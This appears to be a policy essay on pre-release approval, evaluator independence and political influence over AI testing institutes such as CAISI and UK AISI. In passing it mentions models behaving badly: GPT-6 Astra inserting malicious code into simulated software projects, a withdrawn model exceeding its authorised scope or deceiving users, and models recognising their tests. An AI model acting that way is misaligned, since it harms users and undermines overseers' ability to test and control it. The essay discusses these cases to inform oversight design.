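People who want binding sign-off often point to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) define approval regulation as compulsory testing combined with a veto, and they think each strengthens the other. A drug company runs its trials the way the regulator wants because it can't sell the drug otherwise. According to *Certified Safe* (2024), FDA inspectors and experts supervise the early studies of dose and toxicity, and aviation regulators design the tests for new aircraft together with the applicant. An evaluator who gets a nearly finished model a few days before launch has far less influence.

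Carpenter and Ezell then list the conditions that make drug approval workable, and frontier AI falls short on most of them.

Patients in a drug trial take the same molecule as the patients who later buy it. An AI model, however, changes when its developer retrains it or when a customer connects it to new tools, so evidence about one version may not apply to the next.

Drug regulators know to look for harms such as liver damage, whose frequency and consequences researchers have measured for decades. For AI, nobody can assign reliable probabilities to many of the harms that people worry about, and there may be others that nobody has imagined. Testers who deliberately try to provoke bad behaviour may not try the conditions that would cause serious harm, just as supervisors' stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

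Clinical trials are hard to hide because hospitals, funders and regulators all know about them. An AI developer can test a model thousands of times on its own servers without anyone outside finding out. Banks are also easier to watch than AI developers, partly because US agencies employ more than 60,000 bank examiners.

A veto may be harder to enforce for AI models than for drugs. A rejected drug is unlikely to hurt anyone while it is in storage, but somebody could steal a rejected model, and its developer could keep using it internally. Foreign developers might also be out of reach. But training a frontier model takes so much money and computing power that only a few companies can do it, and their data centres are hard to conceal.

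Carpenter and Ezell consider enforcement and the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk the greatest obstacles to requiring approval for AI models, but they don't conclude that it is impossible. In 1906 Congress let the federal government inspect drugs and remove them from the market. In 1938, after a toxic medicine had killed more than 100 people, Congress required a safety review before sale, and in 1962 it required proof that a drug works. AI regulators could learn gradually in the same way, but Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that the first disaster may be hard to recover from.

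Drug-style approval suits redeployment after a fault better than it suits a first release. The regulator already knows the developer and the fault, and can use the old version as something like a control group. How often a model exceeds its authorised scope is also a much more ordinary thing to measure than the probability that humanity loses control of AI. The product is still hard to define, though, because retraining changes it.

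### The case against pre-approval

In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, said the administration was considering an order that would require advanced AI systems to be "proven safe" before release. In a reply published by the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, titled *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, Castro accepts that the concerns about hacking are legitimate but thinks government permission is the wrong remedy.

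He objects to the FDA comparison, arguing that AI models are information products, closer to software or publishing than to medicine, and that the United States has long rejected government approval of speech before publication. This argument is stronger for a chatbot than for a model that operates computers. When GPT-6 Astra tried to insert malicious code into simulated software projects, the worry was more about its actions than its opinions.

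Castro also argues that approval would be slow, noting that safety reviews of new aircraft take five to nine years, while AI companies often develop models in months. The AI proposals before Congress involve much shorter periods, but even a month matters. If the second test in the example takes 30 days and the model would be replaced after 75 days (the gap between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra), waiting eliminates 40% of the benefit. For 1,000 repaired models, society would still gain 235 by waiting, whereas it would lose 1,220 if the developers deployed after one pass. For 1,000 routine updates, waiting would reduce society's gain from 733 to 511. With these numbers, Castro's objection holds for routine updates but not for repaired models.

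A third objection is that other countries will keep producing frontier models, some of which anyone can download. American companies would bear the cost of compliance, and a determined attacker would simply use something else. In terms of the example, if nine-tenths of the harm would happen anyway, the harm that a veto can prevent falls from 99 to 9.9, and society's limit rises to about 9%. That is almost the same as the developer's limit, so there is very little left for a veto to do. (Customers could also get some of the benefit from the other model, which would bring the limit back down.)

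This is a serious problem for a veto over hacking ability, but a smaller one for redeployment, where the harm comes from what the model does while working for its own customers. Blocking that model prevents the harm unless the customers switch to one that behaves as badly. A rule like the one Hassabis proposes would also cover foreign models, although it would be hard to enforce against downloads. Countries with weaker rules also sometimes tighten them. Carpenter and Ezell point out that Europe, which used to regulate drugs more loosely than the United States, moved towards the stricter American approach.

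Castro would rather repair insecure software than hold back the models that find its flaws, and delaying a model could keep a useful tool from the people doing the repairs. One reply is to give them the model first. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models a lab that chooses when to give a new model to defenders and when to give it to everyone. A defender has to build and test a patch, while an attacker only has to turn a flaw into a working attack, so the same improvement in AI speeds up the attacker more. Early access for defenders offsets this advantage and was the lab's best choice in 80% to 95% of the simulated cases, but the inputs came from language models' estimates, so the percentages deserve little weight.

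Early access works less well for a model withdrawn because of its behaviour. A hospital's security team has a strong case for getting the best tool for finding flaws, but a hospital is a bad place to find out whether the model still ignores limits on its authority.

I expect the political objection to last longest. Castro warns that once a release needs government permission, technical decisions become political ones, and that developers would compete on their standing with regulators. A month after he wrote, the administration used export controls to force Anthropic's models offline, without any pre-approval law. So the absence of a formal veto doesn't keep politics out, and a statute with published criteria and appeals might restrain officials better than improvised orders do. But a general approval rule would also give officials leverage over every release, including those nobody has a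 particular reason to doubt.

### How a veto changes what developers do

The example treats the models and the evidence as fixed. In practice, developers decide what to build, how much to test it and what to show the agency, and a veto affects all of these choices.

The most hopeful possibility is that a veto leads developers to produce better evidence. Carpenter and Ezell expect firms to test more when the regulator's standard is higher than their own. They add that drug companies behave well towards the FDA partly because they will need its approval for their next product. Frontier developers release new models so often that this incentive should be strong for them too.

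Drug regulation also gives a rough idea of what happens when a regulator loses its leverage. The FDA often approves a drug on condition that the company carries out further studies. Of 85 such commitments attached to drugs approved in 2008, companies had fulfilled only 26 five years later and had submitted another 8 for review, according to research that Carpenter and Ezell cite. Some studies take a long time, so the comparison with trials before approval is imperfect, but the figures still suggest that a regulator should get the evidence it most needs from a developer before the model returns to service.

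A demanding standard can also lead firms to give up. Henry and Ottaviani (2019), in *Research and the Approval Process*, model a firm that pays for research and wants approval whether or not its product is good, and an evaluator that benefits only from good products. They compare three arrangements:

1. The firm makes a single request, which the evaluator accepts or rejects. The firm stops its research as soon as the evidence is just good enough for a yes.
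2. The evaluator can keep asking for more. It asks for a lot, because the firm pays, and the firm abandons unpromising products earlier.
3. The evaluator commits to a standard in advance. It chooses a more lenient one than it would otherwise insist on, to keep the firm from giving up.

If research and delay cost nothing, the third arrangement is ideal and produces no wrong approvals or refusals. If they cost enough, the first does better because fewer good products are lost for lack of evidence, even though it gives the evaluator the least power. Whatever the costs, both sides do better under the third than under the second, so an agency with a veto should announce its standard before testing begins.

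The evaluator can still say no under the first arrangement, so it isn't quite advisory testing. Henry and Ottaviani compare it to the early days of drug regulation, when doctors and patients decided for themselves whether to use a medicine. AI customers can read a bad report and refuse to buy a model, but someone whose computer is attacked by the model can't opt out. The paper's argument for a weaker veto is therefore less convincing when most of the harm falls on outsiders.

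Loseto, Henry and Ottaviani (2022), in *Regulation with Experimentation*, compare approval with liability and later withdrawal, and conclude that approval should be lenient wherever regulators use it. Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, study activities that are costly to undo and whose harms become clear only after they begin. The case for a strict check before release is much stronger for downloadable models, because nobody can recall them.

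A veto may also lead developers to disclose less. Suppose a developer tests a repaired model three times, and it passes twice and fails once. With the original error rates, *q* is 4.7%, which is within the developer's limit but well above society's. If the developer reports only the two passes, the agency calculates 0.28% and approves the model. The developer would have less reason to hide the failure from an adviser without a veto, because it could deploy anyway, though it might still fear bad publicity. Malladi's model includes this kind of selective reporting. Requiring developers to register each test before they run it and then report every result is a sensible precaution, but it works only if somebody can check for unregistered tests.

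Developers may also avoid the rule by keeping a model just below the threshold for review or using it only internally. Requiring approval may not stop them from building systems that are too risky, either. In the model by Guerreiro and colleagues, a developer chooses how novel its system will be, and the more novel it is, the less anyone knows about its possible harms. A trial on a small group of users then reveals the harm perfectly, and the regulator blocks any system that would do more harm than good. The developer still chooses more novelty than is best for society, because it bears only a small part of the harm from approved systems.

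In the same model, a good regulator can stop a system that turns out badly, so society may be able to accept more ambitious experiments than an unregulated developer would choose. But this result depends on a trial that reveals the harm perfectly, and no current test of a repaired AI model comes close.

Most of this work is theoretical, and the empirical evidence comes from drug regulation. No Western government has yet run an approval system for frontier models, so nobody has measured whether developers would respond mainly by testing more or by disclosing less. A legislature could find out by first requiring approval for redeployment, where there are fewer cases and the developer must already explain a specific failure. It would need to record the repairs that developers abandoned as well as those the agency refused, because a veto also does harm if it discourages developers from submitting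 safe models.

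## Who chooses and pays the evaluator

A developer that needs an evaluator's approval to return a model to service will care a great deal about who the evaluator is. At present, the developer usually chooses. The *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), which describes practice among the big developers in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lets them decide when to bring in outside assessors and how deeply to involve them. Illinois will keep much of this arrangement when its audit rule takes effect in 2028, since developers will commission their own auditors, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

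### How evaluator shopping works

In evaluator shopping, a developer chooses the evaluator it expects to be most lenient. This doesn't require a bribe or a false report. Suppose five organisations are qualified to test a model, and honest differences in method make one the most lenient. The developer can learn which one from published reports, early conversations and past engagements. It hires that evaluator, likes the result and hires it again for the next model. The other four notice who gets the work, and those that need the income have a reason to relax their own methods. If the developer can also keep unfavourable results private, outsiders see only a series of passes.

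In the earlier example, 200 of 1,000 repaired models were still dangerous. If four evaluators each pass 10% of dangerous models and a fifth passes 50%, developers who all choose the fifth will get 100 dangerous models approved, instead of the 20 that any of the other evaluators would approve.

Developers can benefit from shopping between evaluators even when all are equally strict, because every test involves some luck. If each evaluator has a 10% chance of passing a dangerous model, a developer that tries three and publishes only the best result has a 27% chance of getting the model past at least one (1 − 0.9³). With five evaluators, the chance is 41%. These figures assume that the evaluators' errors are independent. Extra attempts help less if the evaluators run similar tests.

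Reporting only the best of several tests by one evaluator has a similar effect. A rule about who chooses the evaluator wouldn't prevent this, but the register of tests described earlier might.

Developers can also choose between countries, by launching first where the review is lightest or by showing a model to one government's institute and not another's. Semafor reported that Anthropic declined to submit a model to a British institute. The report doesn't show that Anthropic wanted an easier examiner, but a company that did want one could do the same. National rules on choosing evaluators can't prevent this, but a country can require its own review before anyone sells the model there.

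A developer gains much more from choosing a lenient evaluator when the evaluator's decision is binding. Suppose a model earns $10 million a day and a refusal would keep it off the market for 60 days, costing the developer $600 million. If a strict evaluator refuses 30% of repaired models and a lenient one refuses 10%, choosing the lenient one saves the developer an average of $120 million per review. Under advisory testing, the developer could deploy despite a bad report, which might cost it $20 million in lost customers. Choosing the lenient evaluator would then save it an average of only $4 million.

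The current market looks fairly healthy in one respect, since neither Anthropic nor OpenAI drops every evaluator that criticises it. Anthropic went back to Apollo in January 2026 after Apollo had advised against releasing an early version of Claude Opus 4. OpenAI signed an agreement with METR in November, less than three months after METR's unflattering report on the Hugging Face attack. But neither evaluator could block a release, so the companies could tolerate the criticism.

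### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on auditors whom clients choose and pay comes from factories in India. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with Gujarat's pollution regulator. Since 1996 the state had required certain highly polluting plants to hire a private auditor, who measured emissions in three seasons each year and reported them to the regulator.

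The scheme's rules included safeguards. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify auditors for inaccurate reports. But many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type of plant in the sample, cost about 40,000.

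The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. Roughly half continued under the old system. For the rest, the researchers changed four things:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. They paid the auditors from a central pool, at a flat 45,000 rupees in the first year.
3. They had engineering colleges repeat a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. These were the back-checks.
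4. In the second year they tied pay to accuracy, with 52,500 rupees for the most accurate half of auditors and 35,000 for the least accurate quarter.

Under the old system, 29% of readings falsely showed a plant meeting the pollution standard. Auditors reported particulate matter over the limit at 7% of plants, compared with 59% in the back-checks. They reported readings just under the limit, where a reading is less likely to attract attention, at 73% of plants, compared with 19% in the back-checks.

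The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at the plants under the new one, so the improvement can't be due only to better auditors joining the scheme.

Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations at plants in the new system, but the reductions came entirely from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings that met the standard barely changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator used its powers. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in under 10% of cases when a plant was less than 1.5 times over the limit, but in more than 70% when a plant was above ten times the limit. Honest reports changed plants' behavior mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them, which is evidence for giving an AI regulator some power to act as well as better information.

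The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so nobody can say how much each one contributed. But reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the accuracy payments began, which suggests that the payments had a separate effect. Gujarat later adopted the reforms statewide. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* explains that software has assigned auditors at random since 2015, so neither auditors nor officials can choose who audits a plant.

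Back-checks would be the hardest part to copy for AI. A second team can return to the same chimney ten days later and repeat the measurement. If a second evaluator finds that a repaired model deceives its users after the first found no deception, the first may have been lenient or may have tried different situations.

### What credit ratings add

Companies that issue bonds also commonly choose and pay the agencies that rate them. If an agency earns its fee only when the issuer uses its rating, the issuer can ask several agencies for a preview and buy the highest rating. In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, reached an agreement with rating agencies that required payment upfront, so that an agency would earn a fee even if the issuer rejected its rating.

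Duflo and colleagues summarise two 2011 studies on the pressure to please issuers. Griffin and Tang compared two teams at one agency that assessed collateralised debt obligations (securities backed by pools of debt). The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the more business-oriented team that issued them, and the gap between the teams predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies from an agency paid by issuers and one paid by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency probably had more business at stake. Both studies support the idea that repeat business affects judgment, but they are less direct evidence of how often issuers rejected a strict agency.

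Some of the comparison with credit ratings doesn't transfer to AI. There are many bond issuers but only about five frontier developers, so an evaluator that loses one client could lose a fifth of its market. Developers also have few well-known evaluators to choose from, and outsiders might notice if a developer dropped one. At least until there are more evaluators, an evaluator quietly going easy on a client it depends on is therefore a more likely problem than a developer openly shopping for a lenient evaluator.

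Feedback on accuracy is also much weaker for AI evaluators than for credit rating agencies. Investors can compare thousands of ratings with how the bonds later performed. There are far fewer frontier models, and catastrophic failures should be rare even among dangerous ones, so a lenient evaluator could look accurate for years. AI evaluation also has no obvious equivalent of the investor who pays for an honest rating, since many of the people a model could harm will never be its customers.

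Having only a few evaluation firms might help, because each would have more reputation to lose. Duflo and colleagues accept this in principle, but note that without oversight, reporting has been unreliable even in very concentrated markets in the United States.

### Accenture's two relationships with Anthropic

According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in embedded evaluation over five years. For now, Anthropic will pay Accenture directly. Anthropic acknowledged in the same announcement that pooled or government money would be better, as Stanciuc pointed out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026).

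Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic and Accenture have a separate commercial relationship, including a joint business group, under a partnership they announced in December 2025. The evaluators' open letter also sets conditions for independence, quoted in AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*: frontier AI companies should not own or govern an evaluator, the evaluator should not have "other significant commercial business with them", and no payment should depend on the evaluator's findings. Accenture appears to fail the condition on other business, although the letter leaves what counts as "significant" open to argument.

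This conflict would remain even if Anthropic paid a fixed fee for the evaluation, because reporting that Claude deceives its users could make it harder for Accenture to sell Claude-based projects to its clients. An internal barrier between Accenture's sales staff and Faculty, the subsidiary that leads the evaluation, would help, but Accenture would still bear any loss of sales.

In Accenture's favour, it is a large firm that could survive losing Anthropic's evaluation work, whereas some small nonprofits could not. The agreement isn't exclusive, and ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership* reports that Accenture will evaluate other developers too. That could make it more even-handed, or it could give it similar commercial ties across the industry.

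### METR and the limits of refusing payment

METR says it accepts no money from AI companies or their executives. That would rule out payment from OpenAI for METR's review of the Hugging Face attack. METR also assessed Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement. In September, Anthropic was discussing a role for METR in embedded evaluation, with METR funding its own work.

This removes the pressure of a fee but leaves the worry about future invitations, which influenced METR and Redwood's Hugging Face report. AFP reports that critics including David Sacks have also questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Such ties don't show that any finding was wrong, but donors and friends can influence a nonprofit too, so it should disclose them as a commercial evaluator would disclose its clients.

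### Choosing the people and the questions

In November OpenAI signed agreements with the research organisations METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi calls them credible partners. But a developer that hires a strict evaluator can still influence the result by choosing who does the evaluation and which questions they investigate. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI can often approve each member of the research team and select which employees they speak to. OpenAI also acknowledged that METR's assignment was narrower than the alignment assessment METR had proposed. In thezvi's reading, none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

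Goodfire will help OpenAI's researchers monitor training and debug unwanted behaviour, which thezvi thinks looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down. This help is useful, but a company that helped repair a model should not decide whether the repair succeeded.

### Too few people outside the companies

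Stricter rules on conflicts of interest would make a staff shortage worse. Most expertise in frontier AI safety is inside the companies that build the models, according to Fortune (2026). METR and Redwood sent only three people to investigate the Hugging Face attack. According to Mother Jones, they had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers.

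Many of the outsiders who know what to examine used to work for a developer. Miles Brundage, who founded the auditing institute AVERI, led policy research at OpenAI. AVERI's founding framework, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), concludes that even the best outside assessments of AI lack features standard in older auditing industries, such as extensive use of non-public information. Excluding everyone who has worked for a developer would leave fewer people able to use that information well. Anthropic suggests cooling-off periods, which would temporarily restrict moves between evaluators and developers.

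Money would attract more people to evaluation. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, says in CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) that evaluators need "a viable business model". Fortune argues that the FRONTIER Act would create a market for independent verification and draw in engineers, auditors and eventually insurers. It probably would, but if developers hire the evaluators, a bigger market also gives them more evaluators to choose from.

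### Random assignment and pooled funds

If a public agency picks one of the five evaluators at random, the chance that a dangerous model passes falls from 50% to 18%, so 36 of the 200 dangerous models get through instead of 100. The lenient evaluator still gets a fifth of the work. If the developer can reject two names before the draw, it will reject two strict ones, and the chance rises to 23%. Letting the developer approve individual team members could have a similar effect.

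The draw also has to be limited to evaluators with the right skills. An expert on biological weapons can't easily judge whether a model has stopped deceiving its users. If only two organisations are qualified, there is little to randomise. After the draw, the developer can still be slow to give the evaluator access.

A pooled fund would keep evaluators from depending on one client for their fees. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, with the Frontier Model Forum convening the founding members and providing the initial funding. But the developers run the Forum, and although they compete with one another, they would all find lenient evaluators convenient. A fund would need a board the developers don't control, and contributions would have to be compulsory so that a company couldn't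 leave after a bad report.

Duflo and colleagues point out that central payment without random assignment would leave plants free to shop for a favourable auditor. Random assignment alone isn't enough either, because an auditor whose fee doesn't cover the work will skimp on it. In Gujarat's statewide scheme, plants still pay, but at a fixed rate. It may therefore be acceptable for an AI developer to pay its evaluator if the developer can't change the fee or choose the evaluator.

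### Rotation and published ratings

Rotating evaluators is supposed to stop them from growing too close to a client. Gujarat's three-year limit on auditors did not prevent widespread false reporting, because each plant also chose its next auditor. Three former chairmen of the US Securities and Exchange Commission supported mandatory rotation of company auditors when Congress was writing the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, but Congress left it out.

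A new evaluator also has to learn the developer's systems from the beginning. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where such startup costs are high. Rotating evaluators would be especially unhelpful just before a redeployment, because the evaluator that found the fault knows best how to reproduce it. The developer shouldn't be able to replace that evaluator until the evaluator has checked the repair.

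Anthropic proposes that government agencies rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their public reasoning. Such ratings could reward good evaluators by improving their reputations. There is some evidence from Gujarat that auditors known for accuracy could charge somewhat more. But as long as developers choose their evaluators, they could also use a public ranking by strictness to avoid the strictest ones.

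An evaluator can also reason rigorously and still reach the wrong answer. To test for this, an agency could adapt the back-check by giving evaluators a model that researchers had trained to misbehave, then recording which of them found the fault. The agency would know the right answer, though evaluators who find planted faults may still miss natural ones.

### Disclosure and a second evaluator

Developers and evaluators could also record each engagement in the register of tests when it begins, and report how it ended. The public would then know if a developer had tried three evaluators and published only one result. An evaluator that stopped early could say so without revealing anything confidential. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI has a small version of this. If OpenAI declines to confirm something its employees told Apollo, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

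Registration wouldn't cover informal conversations before an engagement begins, which may be enough for a developer to learn which evaluators are lenient. It would show that a developer had changed evaluators, but not why. Some changes have innocent reasons, such as a lack of available staff.

A second evaluator helps most when someone other than the developer chooses it. If the developer picks two lenient evaluators that each pass half of dangerous models, 25% of those models pass both. If the developer picks one lenient evaluator and an agency adds a strict one that passes 10%, only 5% pass both. These figures again assume independent errors, which is optimistic when the model can recognise both tests. A second review also leads to more wrong refusals. If each evaluator passes 95% of safe models, about 10% of safe models will fail at least one of the two reviews, compared with 5% under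 a single review. The law would also have to say what happens when the evaluators disagree, and each double review would occupy more of the few people who can do this work.

### Testing by the government

If a government institute does the testing, the developer neither chooses nor pays the evaluator, at least within one country. Anthropic's framework allows for a public body that could eventually replace private evaluators. Gujarat's history is a warning about relying on public inspectors. The High Court introduced private audits there in 1996 because state inspections seemed to be failing. But the Gujarat regulator was responsible for about 20,000 plants, while an AI agency would have only about five frontier developers to watch.

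A government agency would still have to recruit from the same small group of experts, at government salaries unless Congress made an exception. Its staff might hope for jobs at the companies they were testing, and the agency would answer to politicians with their own interests. It would also need a legal right to access, or it would depend on the developer's goodwill, as private evaluators do now.

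The agency could leave routine evaluations to private organisations and repeat a random fifth of them, as the colleges did in Gujarat. Redeployments after dangerous behaviour should be rare enough for the agency to check them all.

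## Industry and political influence over government institutes

Developers and politicians can influence a government institute's findings, and whether anyone acts on them, even when a developer can't choose its evaluator. Between April and July 2026, CAISI lost two directors and stopped publishing its assessments. In September, the White House asked developers not to show new models to UK AISI until American agencies had tested them.

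### Dependence, political orders and self-protection

Capture can begin with an institute's dependence on the companies it tests. Hatheway (2026) writes in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power is privately owned and nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. Under voluntary agreements, the developer also supplies the model and much of the information about it. Staff who learned their methods at a developer may share its assumptions about which risks matter, even if nobody pressures them.

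CAISI's official role adds to the problem. Hatheway notes that CAISI calls itself industry's "primary point of contact" in government, a role that fits poorly with examining that industry. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in 2025 that CAISI would "evaluate and enhance U.S. innovation" (quoted in Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). An office that is supposed to help an industry grow has a reason to avoid findings that would slow that growth.

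Politicians can capture an institute more directly, by replacing its head, suppressing a report or ordering a slow review of a company they dislike. It can be hard to prove that a slow review is politically motivated, because there is usually a technical reason to run one more test.

An institute may also act to protect itself. It may refuse too many models because it fears blame for an accident, like the cautious agency described earlier, or avoid upsetting the companies and officials whose support it needs to keep its role. In June, OpenAI was talking to administration officials about preserving CAISI's power, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* (Hindustan Times, carrying a Wall Street Journal report). That support probably helped CAISI, but it would also make a harsh report on OpenAI's next model more awkward. No public evidence shows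 that CAISI softened a finding for this reason, though outsiders can't check findings it doesn't publish.

### Collin Burns and his successor

In April 2026 the administration chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead CAISI, then replaced him within days. Transformer and PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months*, which cites The Hill, both report that the White House removed him four days into the job. The PYMNTS article attributes the removal to his ties to Anthropic, which had clashed with the administration. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House acted after realising Burns had worked at Anthropic.

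The official account is milder. According to The Daily Signal, Burns was still going through onboarding when the Commerce Department selected Chris Fall, who ran the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. A Commerce official thanked Burns and said the department had decided to go in a different direction.

These accounts agree that the administration changed its mind very quickly, but differ on whether Burns had started. The Commerce official didn't explain the change. The claim that Anthropic was the reason comes from unnamed sources, but several news organisations reported versions of it.

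Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, would have had a conflict of interest in judging Anthropic's models. The administration could have dealt with this by keeping him out of decisions about his former employers. Removing him instead gave CAISI's remaining staff reason to think that the White House's opinion of a company could affect their careers.

Fall resigned in July. The head of NIST, CAISI's parent agency, became acting director, and CAISI still had no permanent leader in November, according to an Associated Press story in La Nación, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*.

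### The halt to publication

The Journal reported in June that officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies implemented Executive Order 14409. White House officials had also made CAISI take down its May announcement of testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. The report relied on unnamed sources. In the statement it quoted, a White House spokeswoman didn't deny the instruction. She said many agencies were working closely together on the president's AI agenda and that Cairncross was protecting Americans while promoting innovation.

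A short pause would have been reasonable while the government decided which agency would test what and which results to classify. But the Associated Press reported on 8 November that CAISI was still not publishing five months later. Members of Congress had been asking why since August.

Some officials saw the halt as part of a struggle over who would control model testing. They thought the executive order had assigned a new group to do work that CAISI was already doing. Whatever the reason for the halt, it left CAISI able only to give private advice.

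### CAISI's part in the June decisions

According to Transformer, CAISI played as minor a role in the delay and later approval of GPT-5.6 as it had in the export controls on Anthropic's models. Transformer cites a Politico list of the officials in the White House's first discussions of Mythos, which included Cairncross, Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and four others, but nobody from CAISI. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic the following Monday.

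CAISI may have had more influence over Anthropic's repair than over the decision to take the models offline. A remark by Amazon's chief executive seems to have influenced that decision more than CAISI's tests did. Industry can therefore influence a decision by going directly to the officials who make it, without influencing the institute.

### Resources compared with UK AISI

The Associated Press puts CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's, while Transformer puts it at about $15 million and says UK AISI has almost six times as much. Most of the difference comes from whether the figure includes CAISI's $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, which is spread over two years and adds $5 million a year to the $10 million Congress appropriated. UK AISI's annual budget is about £66 million, according to the Greek news report *ΗΠΑ* from reporter.gr. At $1.30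 to the pound, that is about $86 million, which is 8.6 times CAISI's appropriation and 5.7 times its funding with the loan included.

UK AISI also has more than three times as many staff as CAISI. But money explains only part of its greater influence. Transformer credits CAISI with some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI. Like CAISI, UK AISI has no direct regulatory powers, but its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI.

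The Trump administration says it wants closer ties of this kind. By October it had renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, citing The Information, reports that the administration was also planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy. A White House official attributed the planned move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) describes a looser arrangement, in which CAISI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

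Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute CAISI's findings to suit the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more prominence and money. Leung's two jobs give some support to the second view, since UK AISI has kept publishing findings uncomfortable for developers. But CAISI's leaders would report to one of the officials who reportedly told it to stop publishing.

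### The American request about UK AISI

In September the Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*, citing Politico. A senior US official said the administration wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models, and that this was its policy for every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, in a story carried by Business Standard as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

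Some later coverage, such as LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*, called this a ban, but Politico's sources described a request, and the published accounts don't identify a law behind it. Anthropic still had good reason to comply, because the government had forced its models offline three months earlier. It didn't give UK AISI its Claude Mythos 5.1 model, saying the model was available only to a set of American organisations. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute*, noted that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. Anthropic may therefore have been deferring to Washington rather than evaluator shopping.

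The official's reason makes some sense for a model that is good at hacking, because American agencies could use early access to repair their own systems. But if the American review came first and took the full 30 days that the executive order allows, and the developer kept its launch date, UK AISI could have only a few days to test the model, or none.

UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that the institute still had early access to some of the world's most capable models. He cited its tests of GPT-6 Astra and its "trusted relationships" with developers. According to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*, the Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed this request. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) cites the Telegraph's account that Britain's AI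 minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied for the change. The White House and the developers didn't immediately comment, but UK AISI later tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra.

UK AISI's access therefore depends on the developer's government as well as the developer. Being the best-funded institute of its kind did not stop it from losing access. It also has reason to be careful about criticising American policy, because it regained access through private diplomacy and could lose it again.

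A British law requiring approval before sale would give UK AISI more leverage, but it probably wouldn't have helped with Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic wasn't yet offering that model in Britain. A country can make testing a condition of entering its market, but it can't easily demand early access to a model that a foreign company hasn't released there.

### Does a veto protect an institute or make it a target?

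As Transformer points out, nobody in the federal government or at the developers is legally required to listen to CAISI. A statutory veto would change that. If a withdrawn model couldn't return without CAISI's approval, officials would have to include CAISI in the decisive meetings, and a developer couldn't treat its report as one opinion among many. Even without a veto, a permanent basis in law would make CAISI harder to abolish. The AI Security and Innovation Act, a House bill, would provide that basis and raise CAISI's funding to $20 million.

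The opposing argument is that a veto would make control of CAISI much more valuable. In the earlier example, a lenient evaluator saved a developer an average of $120 million per binding review, far more than in an advisory review. A lenient director could produce that saving in every review. With ten reviews a year, developers would save $1.2 billion, or 120 times CAISI's annual appropriation. A president would also have more reason to appoint a loyal director, who could delay a disfavoured company's model indefinitely.

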